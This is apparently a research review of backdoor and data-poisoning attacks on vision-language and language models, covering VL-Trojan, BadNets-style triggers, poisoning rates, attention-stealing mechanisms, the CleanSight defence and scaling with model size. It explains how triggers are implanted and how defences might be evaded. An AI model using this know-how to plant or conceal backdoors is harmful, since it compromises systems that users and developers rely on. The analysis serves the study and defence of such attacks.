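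Separating the effect of model size from that of cross-attention spacing would require new connectors, for example in a second 3B model with cross-attention at every fourth layer, like the 9B model. Researchers comparing many sizes would have to fix either the spacing, in which case the connector grows with the language model, or the number of trainable parameters, in which case the spacing usually has to widen. Running the experiment both ways would show whether this choice affects the result.

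A fuller test would use four or more language models from one family, with the same training data, tuning and encoder. Each would receive the same poisoned photographs among the same clean ones. Researchers would test the image trigger and the text trigger separately at every model size. They would also vary the number of poisoned samples and estimate how many it takes for each model to reach an ASR of, say, 50%. That number is a more direct measure of vulnerability than the ASR at 116 samples.

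More repeated runs let the test detect smaller differences between model sizes. If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference in mean ASR between two sizes with n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For example, if σ were 10 percentage points, the standard error would be about 14 points with one run per size and about 6 points with five. Each run should use a new random selection of poisoned samples, with the same selections at every size.

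Measuring the ASR during training, as well as at the end, would also help. Liang and colleagues describe one learning rate and one training length for all their models. A larger model may simply learn the backdoor in fewer steps, in which case a smaller one would reach the same ASR with longer training.

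## OpenFlamingo with zero to four clean demonstrations

Liang and colleagues also tested whether clean demonstrations weaken a backdoor already in the model. They put zero to four correctly captioned photographs in the prompt, followed by a photograph with a trigger, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) each time. The ASR of the conventional triggers fell with more demonstrations, while VL-Trojan's stayed high.

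The attack success rates (ASRs) appear only in a chart, and the text describes only their trend. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives no numbers for the effect of demonstrations either. Still, this test is better controlled than the comparison of model sizes, since only the prompt changes.

The description of the test omits the model's size, the fine-tuning dataset and how the researchers chose the demonstrations. If they kept the settings of their main captioning comparison, SIG and FTrojan started below 1% on COCO and could hardly fall further, so the decline would come almost entirely from BadNets, Blended and ISSBA.

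### The explanation from feature separation

Liang and colleagues think that clean demonstrations build up a context that makes the model rely more on what the photograph shows and less on the trigger. A conventional trigger barely changes the photograph's features, so the model easily goes back to describing the ordinary content. The features of VL-Trojan's images are separate from those of clean images, and on this account demonstrations can't easily break the link between those features and the attacker's answer.

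This account combines the claim that demonstrations shift the model towards ordinary image content with the claim that this shift defeats only triggers whose features resemble clean ones. Liang and colleagues measured neither directly. They didn't track which image features the model used as they added demonstrations, or check whether triggers with more distinct features lost less effectiveness.

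Later work makes the first claim somewhat more plausible. Liang and colleagues studied domain shift and concluded that a trigger competes with the meaningful regions of the image, and that an attack generalises better when the model learns to rely on the trigger instead of those regions. Strengthening the ordinary content could then weaken the trigger. But the study varied the type of data, not the number of demonstrations.

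### How a demonstration can affect the answer

OpenFlamingo follows Flamingo's rule about which image the text can attend to, and this limits what demonstrations can do. Alayrac and colleagues define φ(ℓ) as the index of the last image before text position ℓ, and the cross-attention layers at that position can use only that image's vectors. A prompt with four demonstrations has five images. The first caption attends to image 1, the second to image 2, and so on. The final question and the answer attend to image 5, which has the trigger.

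Earlier images still matter, since the model predicts each token with the probability

p(y_ℓ | y_<ℓ, x_≤ℓ)

where y_<ℓ is all the earlier text and x_≤ℓ is all the images up to number φ(ℓ). The second caption takes in features of image 2 through cross-attention, and the answer then attends to that caption through the language model's ordinary self-attention.

Alayrac and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo without this restriction, so that text could attend to all earlier images. With four demonstrations, it had a CIDEr score of 70.0 on COCO, compared with 86.5 for the restricted model. They suggest that the unrestricted model had trouble telling the images apart.

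Under this rule, the answer's cross-attention goes entirely to the triggered image, however many demonstrations come first, so the demonstration images can't be lowering the ASR by taking cross-attention away from it. The gates on the cross-attention layers can't reduce the triggered image's influence in response to demonstrations either, because each gate is a single number that stays fixed after training.

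Demonstrations can change the state of the text tokens that attend to the image. This could alter which of the image's vectors the tokens weigh most, as Liang and colleagues' explanation requires. It could also make the language model favour ordinary captions whatever the image shows. The demonstrations would then make the attacker's answer less likely without directing the model to the photograph's content.

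Other experiments on OpenFlamingo suggest that the text in the demonstrations affects its answers. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), removing or swapping the demonstration images lowered OpenFlamingo's scores only slightly. Gao and colleagues found that example captions can strongly affect the answer even when the prompt contains no demonstration images. When they replaced the two randomly chosen captions in their zero-shot prompts with captions of photographs similar to the test image, the 9B model's CIDEr score on Flickr-30K fell from 59.5 to 39.2.

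Gao and colleagues suspect that the model copied from the demonstration captions, including details that were wrong for the new photograph. In one example with four demonstrations, it described a dog with a green squeak toy, as in one of the demonstration captions, although the toy in the photograph was yellow. Copying from captions about dogs and musicians could likewise keep a banana out of the model's caption. If so, the effect would depend on how the researchers chose the demonstrations, since similar photographs seem to encourage more copying.

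Research on text-only language models gives another reason to doubt that demonstrations work by directing the model to the input. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) recounts the finding that correctly pairing inputs with labels mattered less than researchers had expected, and much less than showing the model the range of possible labels and the kind of input.

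Researchers could test this on a backdoored OpenFlamingo by shuffling the captions among the demonstration photographs. If mismatched captions lowered BadNets' ASR as much as correct ones, the demonstrations probably wouldn't work by drawing attention to what the photograph shows.

### VL-Trojan's head start

VL-Trojan started near 100%, far above the conventional triggers. This difference alone could produce the pattern in the chart, even if demonstrations weakened every backdoor equally.

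Suppose that for each triggered photograph the model has a margin, the amount by which it favours the attacker's answer over an ordinary caption. It gives the attacker's answer when the margin is above zero. If the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, then

ASR = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If demonstrations lower every margin by the same amount δ, the ASR becomes Φ(μ − δ). The table shows what would happen with δ = 1, an arbitrary value, starting from the measured ASRs on COCO without demonstrations.

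| Trigger | Measured ASR without demonstrations (%) | Hypothetical ASR after an equal shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 99.82 | 97.2 |
| BadNets | 37.30 | 9.3 |
| Blended | 30.72 | 6.6 |
| ISSBA | 10.36 | 1.2 |

BadNets loses 28 percentage points and VL-Trojan loses fewer than three, although the shift is identical. VL-Trojan's line would look almost flat on a chart from 0 to 100%, because of the same ceiling effect that hides differences between model sizes.

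The two explanations overlap, because feature separation is probably a large part of why VL-Trojan's backdoor is so strong. They differ on whether separation gives any protection beyond that strength. A BadNets backdoor with enough poisoned samples to reach an ASR of 99% could test this. It should withstand demonstrations about as well as VL-Trojan if only strength matters, but still weaken noticeably if Liang and colleagues are right about the features, because the patch leaves the image close to a clean one.

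### A second trigger in the question

VL-Trojan probably had its usual text trigger as well as its image trigger in this test, since Liang and colleagues don't mention removing it. The conventional attacks had only an image trigger.

The text trigger may have been strong enough to keep the ASR high by itself. In the tests with substitute encoders, it accounted for most of the ASR with two of the three encoders. The attack might still have succeeded almost every time even if demonstrations had completely disabled VL-Trojan's image trigger.

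The two triggers also reach the language model differently. The text trigger is part of the final instruction, so the model processes it as ordinary text, close to the answer, without the image encoder or cross-attention. In principle, demonstrations can influence it more than the image trigger, because it shares self-attention with all the example captions. But clean demonstrations don't contain the text trigger, so it still clearly distinguishes the last question from the others.

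VL-Trojan's high ASR is therefore weak evidence about image features. Running the test with the optimised image trigger alone would easily fix this. That trigger succeeded almost every time without demonstrations, so the test could show a large fall in ASR. It would miss a small weakening of the trigger, because ASR would stay close to 100%.

### Two prompt formats

In their other tests, Liang and colleagues measured the ASR in the conversational format from fine-tuning and clean performance in OpenFlamingo's captioning format.

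The preprint explains where demonstrations go only for the captioning format. The demonstration experiment measures ASR with few-shot prompts, but the preprint doesn't specify which format the experiment used.

The prompt format affects which trigger could explain VL-Trojan's persistence. If the whole prompt was in the conversational format, the final question contained an instruction that could hold the text trigger, and that trigger could account for the persistence. The captioning format has no instruction and so no obvious place for a text trigger. If Liang and colleagues used it throughout, the optimised image trigger was probably the main reason the attack persisted, which would favour their explanation.

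With the captioning format, though, the starting ASRs could be quite different from 37.30% and 99.82%, because the ASRs in the preprint's tables come from the conversational format. The meaning of "zero" would also be unclear. Liang and colleagues describe their zero-shot prompts as having no examples, but OpenFlamingo's usual zero-shot prompt includes two captions. If they kept that convention, going from zero demonstrations to one would have reduced the number of example captions from two to one.

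A prompt can also mix formats, with demonstrations in the captioning format and a final question in the conversational one. The demonstrations would then show a different style of answer from the one in which the model learned the backdoor, and they can strongly influence how it responds. *Multimodal Foundation Models* describes how Otter, a fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, picked up a concise style from two demonstrations where it would otherwise have given a tedious answer.

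However, a change of style alone wouldn't lower the ASR. Liang and colleagues count any output that contains the target object as a success, whether it is a terse "a banana" or the full sentence from the poisoned data. To lower the ASR, the format would have to weaken the association between the trigger and the object. That could happen if a weakly learned backdoor depends on prompts that resemble those in fine-tuning, since each added demonstration makes the prompt less like them.

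The experiments on Spot the Difference suggest that backdoors don't depend very closely on the wording of the prompt. Training on that dataset instead of LADD lowered BadNets' ASR on COCO but raised Blended's, so the mismatch between training and test did not consistently weaken the attacks. However, the conversational frame was the same in training and testing, and those prompts had no demonstrations, so the format may still have caused at least part of the fall.

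Measuring the ASR without demonstrations in both formats would show the effect of the format alone. If switching to the captioning format were enough to sharply lower BadNets' ASR, image features would not be needed to explain a similar drop after adding captions in that format.

### Matching the attacks before adding demonstrations

The most informative missing control would compare attacks that have the same ASR without demonstrations. This is fairly easy to arrange with a frozen encoder. The features of a triggered photograph depend only on the trigger and the encoder, so changing the number of poisoned samples changes the backdoor's strength but not the separation of its features.

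Researchers could give BadNets more poisoned samples and VL-Trojan's image trigger fewer until both reached an ASR of about 50%, then add the same one to four demonstrations to both prompts and compare the ASRs at each number. If both ASRs fell by similar amounts, attack strength would be enough to explain the published pattern, but if BadNets' ASR fell further, separation would also have an effect.

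A starting point near 50% makes the comparison sensitive. In the margin model above, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations lowers an ASR of 50% by about 4 points but an ASR of 99.82% by less than 0.1 points. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between two attacks at 50% would be about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,000) = 0.01

or one percentage point, so even modest differences would show.

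Reducing VL-Trojan's ASR to 50% might require very few poisoned samples, because the full attack still exceeded 80% with 23. With so few samples, the ASR would probably vary a lot between training runs, so researchers would need several runs for each attack. It would also make sense to match the attacks at a higher ASR, such as 90%. An attack that includes a text trigger would need its own comparison, since mixing it with image-only attacks would bring back the earlier problem.

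Researchers could also use the same models to test the explanation's other claim. Once the attacks match, they can compare correct demonstrations with shuffled captions, captions alone and unrelated text of the same length. This requires no further fine-tuning.

### Newer models and prompts with many images

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of clean demonstrations on a newer VLM. The closest is probably *When Hallucinated Concepts Cross Modals* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025), which examines how vulnerable multimodal few-shot prompting is to backdoors.

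Newer models may not behave like OpenFlamingo. Models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL hold images and text in one sequence, so Flamingo's rule doesn't apply and the answer can attend directly to every image in the prompt. Four demonstrations add four sets of image tokens that compete with the triggered image for attention, which can't happen in OpenFlamingo's cross-attention layers. The size of this effect depends on the number of tokens per image.

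Direct competition could make demonstrations a stronger defence than they are in OpenFlamingo, make little difference, or favour the attacker. A trigger that works by attention stealing, as Zhang and colleagues describe, might also draw attention away from demonstrations.

Models also differ in how much they use demonstrations. IDEFICS is another open replication of Flamingo, trained on different data. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* reports that removing the demonstration images lowered IDEFICS's scores more than OpenFlamingo's, and that using random images lowered IDEFICS's scores even more. Demonstrations may therefore affect a backdoor differently even in two models with the same basic design.

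*From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) reports that the 4B and 9B OpenFlamingo models did worse when given eight demonstrations, while GPT-4o did much better with more. Liang and colleagues tested at most four demonstrations. A model that makes good use of dozens would allow a much stronger test, and VL-Trojan's ASR might start to fall at demonstration counts that OpenFlamingo can't handle well.

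## Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues extended the size comparison to newer and larger models. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters (2B to 32B), mainly to check that their defence, CleanSight, works at every size. While the model is answering, CleanSight detects and blocks image tokens that receive abnormally high attention.

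The tests at each size used a BadNets, a Blended and an ISSBA trigger on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. All twelve attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% without the CleanSight defence and 0% with it. The table gives the backdoored models' percentage accuracy on clean images, without and then with CleanSight.

| Model size | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
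| 2B | 73.1 → 72.1 | 74.6 → 74.0 | 73.0 → 72.7 |
| 4B | 81.1 → 80.9 | 80.8 → 80.9 | 80.8 → 79.4 |
| 8B | 79.7 → 79.7 | 81.9 → 81.2 | 79.8 → 80.3 |
| 32B | 86.3 → 85.3 | 87.7 → 87.0 | 85.3 → 82.7 |

The defence lowered accuracy by one point or less in ten of the twelve cases and by 2.6 points in the worst. Without the defence, accuracy rose from about 74% at 2B to about 86% at 32B, so the models differ in ability even though their attack success rates are identical.

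The Qwen3-VL comparison is better than the one on OpenFlamingo in some ways. All four models belong to one family, and the triggers are only in the images, so a text trigger can't account for the attacks' success. Qwen3-VL's encoder changes between 4B and 8B, but that matters less here because the triggers weren't fitted to a particular encoder.

### Half of the training data

Zhang and colleagues probably poisoned half of the Qwen3-VL training data. The appendix gives no separate rate for these models, and in the main experiments on LLaVA-1.5, half of the 3,000 training samples carried the trigger. VL-Trojan's captioning experiments used a much lower rate, 0.5%.

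A simple calculation shows how much easier a high rate makes the attack. As with VL-Trojan, a model that can't detect the trigger does best by giving the attacker's answer with probability r, the poisoning rate. Its average loss is then

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

and a model that detects the trigger can avoid this loss entirely. H(r) is about 0.69 at a rate of 50% and 0.03 at 0.5%, so training rewards detection about 22 times as strongly at the higher rate. Even a faint trigger may then be worth learning for a model of any size.

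Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only on the 7B LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the ASR on VQAv2 in percent, with sample counts that assume the same total of 3,000.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 37.1 |
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 87.5 | 57.0 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BadNets goes from complete failure to complete success somewhere between 3 and 30 poisoned samples. The Qwen3-VL experiments didn't cover that range, where a difference between model sizes could show up.

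ISSBA did about 20 points better with 30 poisoned samples than with 300. The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the gap probably comes from differences between training runs. Comparing model sizes at these poisoning rates would therefore require several runs per size.

A later paper from an overlapping group used less poison. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) normally poisoned 10% of 3,000 samples but raised the rate when an attack was too weak. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2, they raised it to 30% for Blended and 20% for ISSBA. With the same two triggers, Qwen3-VL-8B reached ASRs of 97.46% and 99.80% at 10%. The two models seem to need different amounts of poison, but the final ASRs don't show this because the researchers adjusted the rates to make every attack strong. LLaVA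 and Qwen3-VL also differ in far more than size, so the difference isn't evidence of a size effect.

### What a score of 100% can establish

Suppose that a backdoor fails on a share f of triggered inputs. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest f that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Most of the LLaVA ASRs that Zhang and colleagues report are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they used 256 test inputs. If they used the same number for Qwen3-VL, a score of 100% means that the true ASR is probably at least about 98.8%, which is strong evidence that the backdoor works in the model they tested.

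ASRs of 100% at all four sizes are not evidence that the sizes are equally vulnerable. In the earlier bell-curve model, a backdoor with an average margin of 3 standard deviations has an ASR of 99.87% and would show no failures in 256 tests about 71% of the time. A backdoor with a margin of 6 would almost never fail. Both would usually appear in the table as 100%, but a disturbance that reduced the margin by 2 standard deviations would lower the first backdoor's ASR to 84% and barely change the second's. This ceiling effect could hide a trend with model size in either direction.

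The 256 tests also all use one trained model, so they don't measure how reliably poisoning implants a backdoor at a given size. For that, n is the number of training runs, which is three per size if each trigger had one run. With n = 3, the formula gives f = 63%. If all twelve runs count as trials of the same kind, f is 22%. Poisoning that fails in one run out of five would still produce twelve successes in a row about 7% of the time.

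Attack success rates (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5 are just as close to 100%. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector, BadNets and Blended reached 100% at both 7B and 13B. ISSBA reached 98.83% at 7B and 99.61% at 13B, a difference of two test questions out of 256. CleanSight lowered all of these rates to between 0% and about 3%. Yang and colleagues found equally small differences between model sizes when they tested captioning with 512 images. BadNets succeeded on one more image with Qwen3-VL-4B than with the 8B model, and TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, succeeded on one fewer.

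A weaker defence gives a rough view below the ceiling. ZIP blurs the picture and then reconstructs it with an image-generating model, which damages the trigger without reliably removing it. Zhang and colleagues measured these ASRs on VQAv2 after applying ZIP:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | LLaVA-1.5 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.47 | 86.33 |
| Blended | 84.77 | 78.12 |
| ISSBA | 74.22 | 76.17 |

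The backdoor survived better in the larger model for two triggers and worse for the third. With 256 questions, each difference is within two standard errors. There is no sign of a consistent effect of model size, though a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

Measuring probabilities instead of counting successes would also avoid the ceiling. *ProjLens* (2026) reports both for backdoors in the connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two attacks had similar ASRs, 98.3% and 97.0%, but the model gave the attacker's text an average normalised probability of 31% for one and 97% for the other. These probabilities aren't strictly comparable because the two attacks were designed to produce different kinds of output, but they would be for a single attack tested at several model sizes.

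### How a trigger steals attention

CleanSight relies on an explanation of how these backdoors work. Each attention head assigns every earlier token, whether image or text, a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues look at the weights from the position where the model is about to produce its next word, and compute for each head

S = (sum of α over image tokens) ÷ (sum of α over prompt tokens)

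For example, a hypothetical head with 0.1 of its attention on the picture and 0.4 on the prompt has S = 0.25. If a trigger swaps the two values, S rises to 4.

In the middle layers of an ordinary model, image tokens receive much less attention than text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reversed this in backdoored models, with the extra attention going to the tokens where the trigger was. They suggest that this attention stealing makes the model follow the user's instruction less closely.

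The ratio separates triggered inputs from clean ones best in layers 10 to 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In these layers its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, is close to 1. Earlier research found that image information starts to influence the text at around layer 10. CleanSight uses layers 10 to 12 in this model. It records the ratios of every head on 200 clean inputs and flags a new input if its ratios are further from the average than those of about 99% of the clean ones. From layer 13 onwards, it blocks the image tokens that received the most attention.

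Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *PurMM*, where they poisoned 10% of the images used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. Attention looked normal in the early layers but concentrated on the trigger in deeper ones. They describe attention moving away from the objects in the picture, not from the text, but both can happen at once because attention weights must add up to 1.

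*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest anomaly in the first layer, on clean images. This doesn't contradict the middle-layer results, because the paper measured something else. It compared how evenly attention spreads within the image in a suspect model and in the developer's original, regardless of how much attention the image receives in total. Poisoning may slightly change how a model processes every image, while the large shift of attention from text to image occurs only with the trigger.

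### Tests of cause and effect

A trigger could draw attention without that attention causing the attacker's answer, so Zhang and colleagues changed the attention directly. In one test, they gradually moved the weights on the image tokens towards a uniform distribution. The ASR fell rapidly, and the backdoor stopped working once the weights were equal, even though the trigger was still in the picture. Altering the pixels had barely reduced the ASR.

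This is good evidence that the backdoor needs attention to concentrate on certain image tokens, but weaker evidence that it needs to take attention from the text. Averaging the weights over the image tokens doesn't change their sum, so S should stay the same in the layer being averaged, yet the backdoor stops working. Averaging also keeps the model from focusing on anything else in the image.

The other test is CleanSight's own pruning. Blocking the image tokens with high attention lowered the ASR to about zero, but removing 90% of the image tokens at random left it at 100% for BadNets and Blended and 98.83% for ISSBA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention stealing causes the backdoor behaviour.

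However, blocking tokens removes their content as well as the attention they receive. This would stop any backdoor whose signal passes through those tokens, even one that takes no attention from the text. To isolate attention stealing, researchers could scale the picture's total attention back to its normal level while keeping its distribution within the picture. If the attacker's answer disappeared, the backdoor would depend on the shift of attention from text to image.

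The random-pruning result is also surprising for BadNets. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, and the patch covers at most about nine of them if the researchers stamped it on at the encoder's resolution. Randomly removing 90% of the tokens would remove all nine about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the ASR should have fallen to roughly 61% if only those tokens carried the signal. Other tokens probably carry it too, perhaps because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the image.

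CleanSight may work partly because it blocks many tokens. By default, it blocks any image token whose attention weight exceeds 0.0001 in at least one head. If the image received only 10% of the attention, spread evenly, each token's weight would be 0.00017, which is above that threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the defence blocks, though a threshold ten times higher also brought the ASR close to zero.

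CleanSight still detected 92% to 100% of triggered inputs when the backdoors were trained with penalties against abnormal attention, and the ASR after the defence was at most 7.4%. This suggests that the attention pattern is hard to avoid, but only three penalties were tested, so an attacker might still find a way to avoid it.

The pattern seems to be fainter when the attacker's output keeps most of the normal answer. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, CleanSight lowered the attack success rate to 0% for BadNets but only to 11.7% for TrojVLM. Zhang and colleagues had also found TrojVLM the hardest attack to stop, and suspect that it shifts attention only mildly.

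### Attention stealing and feature separation

Liang and colleagues attributed VL-Trojan's success to feature separation, the distance the frozen encoder puts between triggered and clean images. The attention-stealing explanation concerns a later stage, inside the language model. The two explanations are compatible, and attention stealing may require feature separation.

The attention weight of an image token depends on a score, which in simplified form is

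score = q · Wt ÷ √d

where t is the token's vector, W is a matrix in the language model, q is a vector from the position that is attending, and d is a constant. If a trigger changes t by Δ, the score changes by q · WΔ ÷ √d. When the encoder produces the same features with and without the trigger, Δ is zero and the trigger can't attract any extra attention.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector, so W stayed the same. The connector must have learned to turn a difference in the encoder's features into vectors that the unchanged language model attends to strongly. With enough poisoned examples, it could learn to amplify even the weak signal from a conventional trigger, which would fit the high attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 50%.

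*ProjLens* supports the view that separation matters after the connector. Its experiments used a small classifier to distinguish triggered from clean images based on the connector's output. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, was between 71 and 98 for four backdoors with ASRs of 82% or more. It was 19 and 56 for two failed backdoors with ASRs of 1.50% and 7.65%, respectively.

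*ProjLens* treats separable features as a prerequisite for a working backdoor. But the classifier was applied to connectors already trained on poisoned data, so poor separation could be a result of the failed attack rather than its cause. Among the successful backdoors, better separation didn't mean a higher ASR, and the one with the highest F1 score had the lowest ASR.

A trigger might also work without taking attention from the text. In the *ProjLens* experiments, poisoned training shifted all image tokens in roughly the same direction, in both clean and triggered images. The shift was larger for tokens whose features had a larger norm (vector length), and the trigger changed these norms. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse, the shared direction corresponded to words such as "I" and "m", as in "I'm sorry". If so, the image tokens themselves would make the attacker's answer more likely,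 and extra attention to them would strengthen this effect.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025), which examines backdoors in pretrained vision-language models, reports that during training, attention moved to the trigger token at nearly the same time as the features changed in a way that let the trigger's meaning dominate the output. This correlation doesn't show which change causes the other, and the paper studied a different kind of model from Qwen3-VL.

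How the connector stores a backdoor may help explain why backdoors work at so many model sizes. Yang and colleagues compared the changes that poisoned and clean training made to the connector's weight matrices. Most of the main directions of change in the poisoned model were within 30 degrees of those in the clean one, but a few were more than 70 degrees away from any of them. Removing these few directions lowered the ASR to 0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and in the 4B and 8B Qwen3-VL models. Removing the same number of random directions from LLaVA-1.5-7B gave erratic results, from no effect to complete success.

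If a few directions in the connector are enough to store a backdoor, a larger language model doesn't need a larger change to acquire one. This applies most clearly when developers train only the connector. It also fits the similar ASRs across model sizes, but so do many other explanations because of the ceiling effect.

### What demonstrations might do: a hypothetical calculation

In OpenFlamingo, clean demonstrations weakened conventional triggers but not VL-Trojan. The demonstration images couldn't compete directly with the triggered image for attention there, as they can in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. No published experiment appears to have measured how demonstrations affect attention stealing, so the following figures are hypothetical.

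Suppose that one trigger token has a score s points higher than those of n other tokens, which all have equal scores. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the trigger's share of attention is

share = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + n)

One picture in LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 tokens, so a picture with a short question takes about 600. Four demonstrations and a final picture, with their text, take about 3,000 tokens.

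| Score advantage of the trigger token | Share among 600 other tokens (%) | Share among 3,000 other tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 83 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |

Demonstrations would hardly affect a very strong trigger, but they would take three quarters of the attention away from a weak one. In the earlier calculation with equal shifts, the same disturbance also affected strong and weak triggers very differently. By the formula, a trigger's score would have to rise by log 5, or about 1.6 points, to make up for five times as many tokens, whatever its original advantage was.

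The dilution of attention is well established. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, each token's share of attention must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens, n, grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a small text-only model that searched for the relevant document among up to 10,000. In one layer, that document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. For images, *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that surrounding image tokens dilute a trigger.

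Several assumptions in the calculation could be wrong for a real prompt. Tokens don't have equal scores, and a model that uses demonstrations well may attend to their captions far more than to an average image token. The trigger may occupy many tokens, especially if it covers the whole picture, and each head distributes its attention differently. A smaller share of attention also may not lower the ASR, because even a small share may be enough to produce the attacker's answer.

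A backdoored Qwen3-VL would be a better test subject than LLaVA-1.5, which can't use demonstrations properly. Researchers could add one to four clean demonstrations and record the ASR and the trigger tokens' share of attention. Replacing the demonstration pictures with blank ones of the same size would keep the number of tokens constant. If blank pictures lowered the ASR as much as real ones, dilution would be a likely cause. If only real demonstrations lowered it, their content would matter more than their length.

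## Poisoning experiments that vary size in contrastive and language models

The OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL experiments don't isolate the effect of model size, because the OpenFlamingo models differ in too many other ways and every Qwen3-VL model scored 100%. Researchers have studied size more closely in other kinds of model. Several found that larger models are easier to poison, but a large 2025 experiment found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments held different things constant.

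### Contrastive image-text models

The most relevant early experiment used CLIP, the kind of model that supplies OpenFlamingo's image encoder. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained small versions of CLIP on photographs and captions from the web. CLIP's training is called contrastive because it makes an image's features more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other images' captions.

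Contrastive training has no labels for an attacker to change, so Carlini and Terzis stamped a small patch on some photographs and gave them captions about the target object. Training can fit such a pair by moving either the image's features or the caption's, but only moving the image's features plants a backdoor in the image encoder. They used many different captions to make this the easier solution.

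Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) precisely would have required thousands of hours of computation, so they measured how similar the encoder makes two unrelated photographs when both have the patch:

z = (mean similarity with the patch − mean similarity without it) ÷ spread of the similarities without it

In one model, the mean similarity was about 0.1 without the patch and 0.78 with it, a difference of five standard deviations.

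Carlini and Terzis trained eight models for each setting. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, z was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With about 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Size therefore mainly affected how often the attack worked, since a successful run with 5 million parameters produced about as strong a backdoor as one with 30 million. This pattern would be easy to miss with only one training run per size.

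They also varied the amount of clean data. With 300 poisoned samples, the attack worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million samples, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned samples, it weakened once the dataset reached 2 million samples. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the captions, the attack also needed more poisoned samples to achieve similar success on a larger dataset, but that dataset was also noisier.

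The number of samples needed also depends on the attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, Carlini and Terzis reached an ASR of about 50%, while *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes an almost perfect ASR for attacks on CLIP.

These experiments poisoned the image encoder, whereas VL-Trojan attacks a model whose encoder is clean and frozen. They suggest that a larger encoder may be easier to poison, but they don't show what happens when a larger language model is attached to the same encoder. The largest model tested was also only about a tenth the size of the encoder in the smallest Qwen3-VL.

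### Early experiments on language models

Experiments on text-only models cover a much wider range of sizes, but they are indirect evidence about VLMs. Their triggers are text, so no image encoder can weaken the signal. The researchers also train the language model itself, whereas OpenFlamingo's language model stays frozen.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 samples. They used 100 poisoned samples to teach the models to classify any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. The 3B model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts with the name, more than twice the rate of the 770M model, which left little room for a further rise at 11B.

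Size had a different effect when the attacker's goal changed. In a second attack on the same models, Wan and colleagues tried to make them give useless answers to any task that mentioned the name. The largest model was the most robust, with scores falling by 25.0 points in the 11B model compared with 36.9 in the 770M model.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, noted that these results were mixed, came from a single family of models and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They used the poisoned samples to train one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, expressing a political bias, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Only the insecure code is a backdoor, since the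 other two have no trigger.

Bowen and colleagues estimated the effect of size with a regression of the form

learned score = a + b · log N

where N is the number of parameters and a differs between model families and poisoning rates. The learned score is the increase in the unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Behaviour | b after five epochs | p-value | Increase in score for a tenfold larger model |
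|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code (backdoor) | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models were more susceptible on average, but the evidence is weakest for the only backdoor, where the estimate could be due to chance.

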